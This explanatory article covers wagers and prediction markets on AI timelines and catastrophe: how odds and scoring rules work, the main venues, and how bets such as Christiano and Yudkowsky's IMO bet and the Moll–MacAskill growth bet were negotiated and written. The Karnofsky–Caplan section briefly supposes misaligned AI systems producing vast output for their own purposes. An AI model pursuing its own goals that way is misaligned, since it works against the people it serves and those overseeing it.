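# Betting on AI timelines and AI catastrophe: how wagers and prediction markets are set up, priced and settled

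## What a bet on AI is and where such bets are placed

A bet on AI is a contract between people who disagree about the future. They name an event, such as a benchmark score or a rate of economic growth, set a date, and each put up a stake that they lose if they are wrong. An early example is *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, predicted that by 2029 no machine would have passed the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in a text conversation. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, bet that one would, and $20,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Today people also place such bets on prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens.

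Onlookers quote these bets mostly for the probabilities in them, and getting a probability out of a bet takes a little arithmetic.

### Odds, prices and probabilities

Odds of 4:1 against an event mean that someone who backs it with $1 wins $4 if it happens and loses the $1 if it does not. If the event has probability p, the backer's expected profit in dollars is 4p − (1 − p), which is zero when p is 20%. This break-even probability is called the implied probability. Odds of a:b against imply a probability of b/(a + b), so even odds imply 50%.

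Prediction markets quote a price instead of odds. For example, a contract might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The buyer risks 30 cents to win 70, while the seller risks 70 cents to win 30. The buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 30% probability, so the price in cents is the implied probability in per cent. Buying at 30 cents is the same bet as taking odds of 70:30 against, or about 2.3:1.

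Now an invented milestone: before the end of 2028, a robot assembles a flat-pack wardrobe at a public trial with no human help. Ana thinks this 60% likely and Ben 20%. They settle on a price of 40 cents and trade 100 contracts, so Ana puts in $40, Ben puts in $60, and the winner takes the $100. Each works out an expected profit from their own probability:

- Ana: 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20
- Ben: 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 = $20

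Both expect to make $20, but they can't both be right, because nobody else is adding money to the pot. If the true chance is 45%, Ana's side is worth $5 and Ben's is worth minus $5. Still, any price between 20 and 60 cents looks profitable to both of them, and changing the price only changes how they split the $40 of combined profit they expect. At 55 cents, Ana would expect $5 and Ben $35.

This limits what an outsider can infer from a bet. If Ana is betting to make money, her agreeing to 40 cents shows that she thinks the milestone has a more than 40% chance of being reached, but not whether she puts that chance at 45% or 99%.

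Delay also lowers the value of a payout, because money held today can earn interest in the meantime. Economists call this the time value of money. At 4% interest, 30 cents grows to 44 cents in ten years, so a buyer can expect a 30-cent contract that pays $1 in ten years to beat a savings account only if they think the event is more than about 44% likely.

### Two disputes, not one

People bet on two questions about AI and often conflate them. The first is when AI will reach some level of capability. In these bets, the fast side wins if AI reaches the milestone by the deadline, and otherwise the slow side wins. The second is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. From here on, a pessimist is someone who gives such a catastrophe a high probability, often within years, and an optimist is someone who gives it a very low one, regardless of what either expects of AI's capabilities.

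Kapor and Kurzweil's bet is only about capabilities, since a machine could pass their test in 2028 without harming anyone. The growth bet between the economist Ben Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill also counts as a capabilities bet, whereas the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether humanity will survive until 2030.

A person can hold either short or long AI timelines and be either optimistic or pessimistic about catastrophe. Someone can expect machines to outdo human researchers within two years and also expect them to follow instructions. Someone else can expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in the 2050s and think it will probably kill everyone when it arrives.

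The questions of timelines and catastrophe are linked because AI can't cause a catastrophe by 2030 unless AI capable of causing one exists by then. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 15% chance must therefore give the capability at least 15%. Missed milestones count against a pessimist who expects catastrophe soon, but much less against one who expects it at a distant date. Milestones that arrive on time give an optimist no reason to pay, since the optimist may have predicted all of them and still expect no catastrophe.

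### Where people place these bets

The simplest bets need no venue. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk (2019) writes from experience that an email confirming the terms is enough between trusted friends. When the bet is larger or trust is lower, the two bettors can pay into a joint investment account that goes to the winner, but this ties up the money for the whole period and doesn't stop either person from cheating or disappearing. Anyone can bet this way, at any odds both sides accept, subject to local gambling law. Bettors risk their money and, if they bet in public, their reputation for paying.

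Long Bets is a public register of wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. It opened in 2002 and still resolves bets, though Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that it "never really caught on". Anyone willing to use their true name can publish a prediction for $50 if the foundation approves it, and anyone else can challenge it. Bets are at even odds, must run for at least two years and require at least $200 from each side. Both sides publish their reasons. The foundation decides who won if the two sides disagree or one of them has died.

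Bettors on Long Bets never get money back. Their stakes count as donations to the winner's chosen charity, and the foundation keeps half of the investment growth. Over 30 years at a 6% return before inflation, jefftk calculates that the foundation would keep 41% of the final sum. In a second post, *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk (2019) calculates how sure of winning a bettor must be for a bet to be better than giving the money to a charitable fund now. At the same 6%, $200 in a fund that keeps all its growth becomes $358 after ten years, while a winning $200 bet delivers $558, so the bettor must be about 64% sure of winning, or about 85% sure for a 30-year bet. An even-odds bet on a distant AI milestone therefore suggests much more than 50% confidence if the bettor has done this calculation, though many people presumably bet there for the publicity instead.

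Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and enter a probability rather than trade, and the site scores the forecast once the answer is known. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction for each question, a median of all the forecasts that takes into account when people made them. Forecasters compete mostly for a place on the leaderboard, but some tournaments pay cash. These tournaments allow one entry per person, and Metaculus excludes bots from the prizes unless a tournament's rules allow them.

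Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. New users start with about 1,000 mana and can never cash it out, according to Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review*, which describes the site as of November 2026. Ahmed, in *Manifold Predictions Review*, gives the minimum age as 13 and reports no identity check. Users write their own markets, so the site can host AI questions too narrow for other platforms. Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version with cash prizes for a while, but told its investors in March 2025 that it had closed that version, partly because US regulation had changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* explains that people value mana because a balance built up by good trades works as a reputation score. Users can also buy mana with real money, which would make a balance a poor measure of reputation, so Manifold bases reputation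 on trading profits.

Polymarket and Kalshi take real money. Polymarket runs two exchanges with different rules on who may trade. The larger, international one must exclude Americans under a 2022 settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. In June 2026 Polymarket's *Geographic Restrictions* also listed Britain, France, Germany and Australia among the countries where nobody could place an order. By December Polymarket had sorted its restrictions into groups. Places under US sanctions were blocked completely, while users in others could close existing positions but not open new ones.

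Americans have had a separate Polymarket exchange since late 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the trade site InGame found its app open to new users without an invitation code. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports executives' assurance that this exchange is kept separate from the international one, so a price quoted on the international exchange may not be available to Americans. But in October 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-US agency is again probing if Polymarket broke 2022 settlement, sources says* reported that the CFTC was investigating whether the company had done enough to keep US users off the international exchange.

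Kalshi is a US exchange under CFTC rules. Users must be at least 18 and provide enough personal information to verify their identity, according to Kalshi's *Signing Up as an Individual*. Kalshi also accepts residents of many other countries. Its legal position in the US is not fully settled. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* reports that in November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Maryland could enforce its sports-betting laws against the company, with the two majority judges giving different reasons. That case concerned sports, which differ from contracts on benchmark scores. UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi platform*, citing CNBC, reports that prediction markets have lost three appellate cases and won one, and expects the question of state power over sports contracts to reach the Supreme Court.

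A Senate-approved bill mentioned in the same article matters more for AI. It would ban exchange contracts whose outcome could reasonably be expected to depend on a person's death. If it becomes law, contracts on AI capabilities would presumably remain legal, but a contract that pays out when AI kills a large number of people would appear to be banned.

The same bet can have quite different odds in different places. Long Bets set even odds for Kapor and Kurzweil, as it does for everyone. On 13 July 2025, the play-money market Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil 60%. Metaculus's version, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), stood at 85% on 30 October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Three and a half months of AI news separate these two figures, so the choice of venue doesn't explain the whole gap.

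### Telling good forecasters from lucky ones

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in five events given a 20% chance should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts. If ten unrelated events each really have a 20% chance, there is still about an 11% chance that none of them happens. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. If a fifth of all AI milestones arrive on time, a person who gives every milestone a 20% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely to be on time.

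Scoring rules reward knowledge as well. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25. For the wardrobe:

- Robot succeeds: Ana (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, Ben (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- Robot fails: Ana (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, Ben (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

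The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best, and higher is better:

- Robot succeeds: Ana ln 0.6 = −0.51, Ben ln 0.2 = −1.61
- Robot fails: Ana ln 0.4 = −0.92, Ben ln 0.8 = −0.22

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Simply awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the right answer would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly gives 17% to rolling a six averages 0.72, while one who shades the forecast down to 5% averages 0.80.

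The log score and the Brier score diverge when forecasts are close to certain. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out to be wrong, the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, whereas the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, because it can't exceed 1. For catastrophe, where the two sides may disagree over whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, the log score would penalize a confident mistake more heavily, if anyone survived to compute it. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% on a yes-or-no question, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million can't enter that forecast there.

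A question like "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end. Forecasters could exploit this by claiming near-certainty early on and lowering their forecasts later, so when a question resolves early, Metaculus removes the advantage by filling the remaining time with scores of zero. A list of settled private bets on AI has no such correction. People who bet on fast progress can win before the deadline, while those who bet against it have to wait, so a count made partway through will overstate the success of those who bet on fast progress.

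## Finding a statement on which the two sides disagree

Unlike Ana and Ben, real opponents have to find a milestone to bet on, and they often fail. They need a public event to which they assign different probabilities, with a deadline both can accept. People who disagree completely about how AI will turn out often assign similar probabilities to such events, because they expect much the same things from the next two years.

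Suppose a pessimist gives AI a 50% chance of killing everyone by 2045 and an optimist gives it 0.1%. Both follow the field closely, and they put the chance that next year's best model will beat this year's on some coding test at 92% and 90%. They could go through a hundred such statements without finding a difference large enough to bet on. The events they disagree about are twenty years away, so they would wait a long time for evidence, and if AI does kill everyone, nobody will be alive to collect.

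Some pessimists also make few firm predictions about what will happen before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, for example, has held that the final outcome is easier to predict than the events leading to it. Someone who believes this spreads their probability widely over near-term events and seldom calls one almost impossible or almost certain, so an opponent has little to bet against. The position is consistent, just as a doctor can be sure that a disease is fatal without knowing what the next blood test will show.

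### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

The best-documented search for such a statement is by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that AI would change the economy gradually, over years, before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change with less warning. On 14 September 2021 he wrote a running response to the essay, and the two argued about it into November.

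Christiano said he was happy to bet about anything and listed questions on which he expected Yudkowsky to do worse. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't tell what Christiano's view ruled out. For example, he could imagine AI making shocking progress on theorem proving in 2023 and winning a top maths contest in 2024, and Christiano then explaining that the earlier models had simply been small.

In the meantime, Yudkowsky judged new results himself. In the autumn instalment by Christiano and Yudkowsky, he counted one as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he thought that EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view if the reports were true. This is a weak test, because Yudkowsky was deciding after the event what Christiano's theory had predicted.

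Yudkowsky also named things he thought likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano replied that he hadn't predicted two of these, since he didn't expect many such programmers either, and didn't expect a $10 trillion model until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

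Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, and gave a probability of more than 25% to four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. That threshold is lower than a doubling in four years, which takes about 19% a year. Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so Christiano would have had to concede when the end looked close, on rather arbitrary conditions. The two also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

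They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which high-school students get three problems on each of two days and four and a half hours per day to solve them. The IMO Grand Challenge called for an AI that could win a gold medal there. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. When he noticed that the challenge required developers to publish their AI before the contest, he still gave a probability of more than 16% that an AI capable of winning gold would exist by the end of 2025.

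Christiano's first guess was that an AI would not win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and at one point he put the chance below 4%. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8% for gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem at one of those contests, and wrote down a rule for choosing that problem, which would usually select problem 6.

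Christiano held his view about the hardest problem more firmly than his view about the gold medal, because winning a medal depends partly on luck. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, some years' problems can be solved by brute calculation, and AI would get several attempts. A former IMO silver medallist replied that Christiano's two probabilities were still too close together. In 2015, for example, a specialised program might have handled the five easiest problems without being able to make any progress on the sixth. Yudkowsky didn't give a probability for the hardest problem, so they bet only on the gold medal, staking credibility rather than money.

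### What a win was worth

Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit means that an onlooker should double their trust in one person relative to the other. The rule behind it is Bayes' theorem: multiply the relative trust by the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to what actually happened. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16% flat, as Christiano eventually did:

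- Gold: 0.16/0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- No gold: 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1, and log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit, for Christiano

An onlooker who began by trusting Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would therefore end at 2:1 for Yudkowsky or 1.1:1 for Christiano, depending on the outcome. A commenter objected that these updates were far too large, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

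Both men thought gold unlikely, so the lopsided payoff doesn't favour Yudkowsky. At his own probability of 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At his own 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. The two had argued for weeks before reaching this bet. By comparison, Ana and Ben, with 60% and 20% on their wardrobe, would each expect to gain about half a bit.

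Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", the abrupt change that Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change would double his odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second would slightly more than double them. He would raise his probabilities somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and he wouldn't change them at all if it won silver or bronze.

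This was generous for a bet that, by his own account, mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it revealed little about deep facts about intelligence. He also thought it revealed little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. Other questions would have been more informative, but the two of them hadn't found one they disagreed on.

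### Gold without the hardest problem

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about the bet, put the chance of gold at 45%. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five of the six problems within the students' time limits and without tools. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists had graded the proofs and awarded 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced a result graded by the IMO's own coordinators. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had the same score on the same five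 problems.

Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market paid out to those who had bet on gold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and no AI solved it at the 2025 contest. Christiano's forecast about that problem did well, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for it, so it can't be used to score Christiano against him.

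Before the contest, Christiano commented on the Manifold market that public progress in maths since 2021 was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his very low first estimates to overrating the difficulty of tasks in his own domain (he competed at the IMO in 2008) and to adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the thing he most disagreed with.

Any search like this is prone to adverse selection. If two people go through fifty statements and keep the one with the widest gap between their estimates, they will often keep one that one of them has misjudged. Part of Christiano's gap closed within a week, after he looked at the problems, even though no AI had made any progress in that time.

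Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal revealed little about AI because of the problems that happened to come up. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and problem 6, which they failed to solve, at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 Google announced that a model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof solved an IMO problem rated 40. Epoch AI does see an advance in reliability, since each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

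But Epoch AI is comparing July 2025 with the spring of 2025, while Christiano made his forecast in 2021. Compared with what he expected then, AI that could solve medium-difficulty olympiad problems was surprising, and it would count in Yudkowsky's favour even if no AI had won gold. The difficulty ratings do show how much the formal outcome depended on which problems were set. In a normal year, with two hard problems instead of one, the same models might well have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

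By July 2025 the promised update was also out of date. Mowshowitz noted that many people gave transformative AI far more than a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 40% chance of arriving by dates like 2029. In a comment on Christiano's original post, one reader responded to the result by admitting they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Boom and collapse on the same side

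Another way to find a disagreement is to bet on an outcome so large that both sides accept its importance, and wait for the result. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Bryan Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the exact terms of their bet.

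Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real gross world product (the value of everything the world produces, after inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The payment rises with consumer prices. Caplan judges whether either condition has plausibly come true. He has named backup judges in case either bettor dies, but then nobody pays.

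Fourfold growth in twenty years is about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in human history, so this is a reasonable bet on whether something enormous will happen to the economy. He risks $1,000 to win $5,000, which implies a probability of 1/6, or about 17%.

Karnofsky wins the bet if there is either a boom or a collapse, so it doesn't separate optimists from pessimists. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a boom and no chance of a collapse should take his side, and so should someone who sees the reverse. Caplan, on the other side, is himself an optimist, because he expects nothing dramatic from AI any time soon. If Karnofsky wins, onlookers will learn that people who expected slow change were wrong about the economy, but they will have to look at which condition came true to learn anything about the danger of AI.

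Even those terms might not isolate a disagreement about AI. Caplan has agreed to count production that official statistics would miss, and the example Karnofsky had in mind was misaligned AI systems producing huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes. A pessimist could regard that outcome as a disaster, but it would count towards the fourfold boom. The conditions also don't mention AI, so Karnofsky would win the bet if a nuclear war halved world product.

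Two separate bets, one on fourfold growth and one on a fall by half, would at least show how likely each man thinks each outcome is. A pessimist who won the second bet would still have trouble collecting.

### Short-run stand-ins

Few people want to wait until 2044, so bettors look for a measure that should change sooner if AI is about to transform the economy. Unemployment is a popular choice. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet that Vasco Grilo and Manheim agreed to on 19 May 2025. (A superforecaster is someone chosen for measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.) If US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027, Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice. Otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even if the probability of unemployment that high is one in three.

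Grilo mostly thinks of AI as normal technology and was looking for bets against short timelines. Manheim cited shorter timelines, but also US economic policy and the growing risk of a recession. He will win if a trade war pushes unemployment above 8%, even if AI has replaced no one. He estimated that the bet was pretty close to fair, and said he made it mostly to put his views on the record. Another forum user, Dan Keys, objected that onlookers learn more when both sides expect a clear profit, and that people keen to bet on principle often accept odds at which they expect to gain nothing.

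A higher threshold makes an ordinary recession less likely to decide the bet, but it also pushes both sides' probabilities towards zero. Before the bet, Grilo's median forecast for unemployment in 2027 was around 4%, about the same as in 2024, and Manheim's was above 6%. With a threshold of 6%, their probabilities would presumably have been further apart than at 8%, but an ordinary recession could easily have decided the bet.

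The essayist Freddie deBoer ran into the same problem when he offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would still look normal on 14 February 2029. DeBoer set his unemployment limit at 18% because the pandemic had already pushed the rate to about 15% without AI, and readers complained that he could hardly lose on that condition. But he had bundled it with others, such as a minimum labour force participation rate, and had to be right about all of them. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance. Bundling can lower the odds this much even when every condition looks safe. Ten independent conditions that each have a 95% chance of holding have only about a 60% chance of all holding. Bundling also makes it hard to see which condition the two sides disagree about.

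Energy use may be a better stand-in. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Thomas Kwa suggested betting on whether global energy consumption will rise by 25% within a single year before 2035. He cited a median of 30% among AI experts and below 1% among superforecasters, a far wider gap than Christiano and Yudkowsky ever found. Kwa put the probability above 25%, and Grilo offered to pay him $12,000 if it happened, against $4,000 from Kwa if it didn't, which breaks even at 25%. Kwa thought the bet slightly favourable but declined because he suspected that financial markets would offer better odds on something so unlikely. Someone who expects fast growth later can still agree with the slow side about the next two years. Kwa had sided with Grilo on unemployment in 2027 because he thought robotics would not have time to develop by then.

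All these stand-ins count as capabilities bets, so an optimist and a pessimist can end up on the same side.

### Writing both probabilities down first

Two people can find a disagreement faster if they compare probabilities before negotiating terms. They draw up a list of candidate statements, and each privately writes a probability beside every one. They then compare their numbers and drop any statement where the two are close. If they negotiate terms first, they can spend weeks defining a word such as "medal" before they notice that they nearly agree.

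Whether two people's probabilities are too close for a bet depends on what they want from it. If they want money, the gap in percentage points matters. With a $100 pot, each point of difference adds $1 to the sum of the profits they each expect. A bet meant to provide evidence depends instead on two ratios, one between their probabilities that the event will happen and one between their probabilities that it won't. The table uses 1% as the superforecasters' figure on energy.

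| Statement | Two probabilities | Combined expected profit, $100 pot | Credit to the higher forecast if it happens | Credit to the lower forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better coding model next year (invented) | 92% and 90% | $2 | 0.03 bits | 0.32 bits |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 16% and 8% | $8 | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| Robot assembles a wardrobe (invented) | 60% and 20% | $40 | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
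| Energy use up 25% in a year before 2035 | 30% and 1% | $29 | 4.9 bits | 0.5 bits |

If a statement remains, both people should spend an hour reading about it and then write down their estimates again, since Christiano's changed a good deal when he did this. They should also write down how much each outcome would change their view of the main dispute. If neither outcome would change either person's view, they can still bet for the money.

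If two people cross out every statement on their list, each can look for another opponent. For example, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet in which Michael Vassar took the other side at even odds. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who gave probabilities of 8% and 16%, would both have wanted Vassar's side of that bet.

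## Writing terms that can be settled

To bet on a statement they disagree about, two people have to write it precisely enough that a stranger could tell, years later, who won. The growth bet of August 2026 is a good model because its terms are only a few pages long and nearly every clause rules out some way of winning or losing by accident.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the full terms of a bet that Ben Moll proposed on X on 14 August. William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they had a deal by 16 August. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person (the country's output, adjusted for inflation, divided by its population) rises by at least 15% within a year, measured from its earlier peak, by the end of 2033. MacAskill staked $10,000, and Albanie and Cohen staked $25,000 each. Against their $60,000, Moll pledged $40,000 and Andrew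 Ho $200,000, so the odds are 4:1 and the implied probability of such growth is 20%. The economics blog Marginal Revolution sided with Moll in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) but thought the disagreement was genuine.

### Measuring the growth

The bettors chose one data series, the quarterly, seasonally adjusted figure for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Without a named series, each side could later pick the measure that favored it. Annual averages, for example, can show much lower growth than quarterly data. If output per person is flat for a year and then climbs steadily by 15% over the next four quarters, the second year's average is only about 9% above the first's.

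The terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. This rule excludes rebounds from a recession, such as the recovery after Covid, which the terms give as an example. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown by almost 18% in that year but is no higher than before the recession. The rule can also understate a real boom. If output per person drops by 10% and AI then raises it by 20% in a year, it ends up only 8% above the old peak, and the fast side needs the boom to continue.

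Only human beings count towards the population. If statisticians ever counted one AI system as a resident for every three people, measured GDP per person would fall by a quarter, and the fast side could lose during the boom it had predicted. This seems far-fetched, but it took only one sentence to rule out. Moll posted the clause about recessions and MacAskill posted the clause about humans, so each man guarded against an accident that would have made him lose the bet.

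Some odd outcomes remain possible. The fast side would lose even if output per person grew 12% a year from the end of 2026, which would more than double it by the end of 2033. If 14% of Americans died while AI kept output steady, the fast side would win, because output per surviving person would rise by about 16%.

### Estimates, revisions and disputes

The BEA publishes a first estimate for each quarter and revises it as more data come in. The fast side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. The slow side wins if none has appeared by the time the BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

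If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Without this rule, $240,000 could change hands over a first estimate of 15.1% that the BEA lowers to 14.8% a month later. Half a point on either side presumably covers most revisions, though revisions might be larger if AI were changing the economy that fast.

Once the bet has settled, later revisions don't reopen it. This slightly helps the fast side, because they can win if the BEA revises an old quarter upwards before the bet settles, but they don't have to return the money if it revises the figure down after payment.

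The terms don't require the new level and the old peak to come from the same release, but they should. The BEA currently states the series in 2017 dollars and could change the base year before 2033, and comparing figures across two base years would be meaningless. A sensible arbiter would sort this out, but the bettors haven't chosen one. If the result is disputed or ambiguous, perhaps because the BEA has abandoned the series, a neutral third party "to be chosen" later will decide. By then the bettors will know what the dispute is about and which candidates are likely to favour them, and they have no procedure for breaking a deadlock. It would have been easier to agree on a name in August 2026, when neither side knew what ruling it would need.

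### Who pays whom

All amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with US consumer prices. At 3% inflation, a fixed $40,000 would lose almost a fifth of its purchasing power in seven years.

The $300,000 is the total staked in three separate bets. MacAskill has one with Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each have one with Ho for $25,000 against $100,000. If Ho failed to pay, Albanie and Cohen would lose their winnings, but Moll would still owe MacAskill his $40,000. If the bets were pooled, all three winners would have to argue over how to divide what Moll had paid. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity of his choice working on AI safety or similar risks, and the other four bettors would receive cash.

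The bettors haven't put any money in escrow, an account that a third party holds until the result is known. This means they don't have to lock up money for seven years, but they face counterparty risk, the risk that the loser doesn't pay. They agreed the bet in public under their own names and rely on reputation instead of escrow. The terms don't cover what happens if one of the five dies or goes bankrupt.

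### Output, energy and "130%"

Three years earlier, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders had agreed a similar bet about the whole world. Caplan reproduces it in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product or world primary energy consumption has exceeded 130% of its previous yearly peak in any single year. Sanders would then pay him whatever $4,000 invested in July 2023 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had become worth. If neither happens, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 invested in the same way.

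Barnett expects fast growth because an AI workforce could expand quickly. People can build computers much faster than they can raise children, and they can copy software very cheaply. Caplan expects shortages, distribution problems and above all regulation to hold growth back. He took a version of the bet that has half the stakes, omits the energy condition and is void if either man dies.

Energy use is a sensible second condition, since a rapidly expanding AI economy would need a lot of power even if statisticians missed much of its output. But joining the two conditions with "or" gives Barnett two ways to win. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of being met, he would have a 19% chance of winning. In practice they would probably be met together, and forecasters expected the energy condition to take longer. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *In which year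 will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was January 2055, compared with August 2073 for energy. Dropping the energy condition therefore probably reduced Barnett's chance of winning only slightly. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning.

The phrase "130% of its previous yearly peak" means a rise of 30%, but it is easy to misread as a rise of 130%. Caplan asks in his post how world product is supposed to "more than double in a year". Perhaps he had Barnett's wider predictions in mind, but he loses the bet if world product rises by more than 30%. Writing "more than 30% above its previous peak" would have avoided any doubt. The terms he published also don't name a data source, and measured growth in world product can differ depending on how economists convert currencies.

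### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Economic statistics are a poor measure of what AI can do, so people who want to bet on its general ability have to define that ability themselves. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has also promised to donate his own stake if he wins, so the winner effectively decides where all $22,000 goes.

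The table summarises the tasks, along with what the judges would still have to decide.

| Task | Left to the judges |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers and explain its characters | How many films, and how to test for laughing in the right places |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
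| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Whether they match the *New York Times* in length and quality |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | How many games, and how unfamiliar |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Who has to find them persuasive |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | How to establish that there are no bugs |
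| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | What counts as that calibre without the prize |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | The same, for screenplays |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | How to recognise one soon after it is made |
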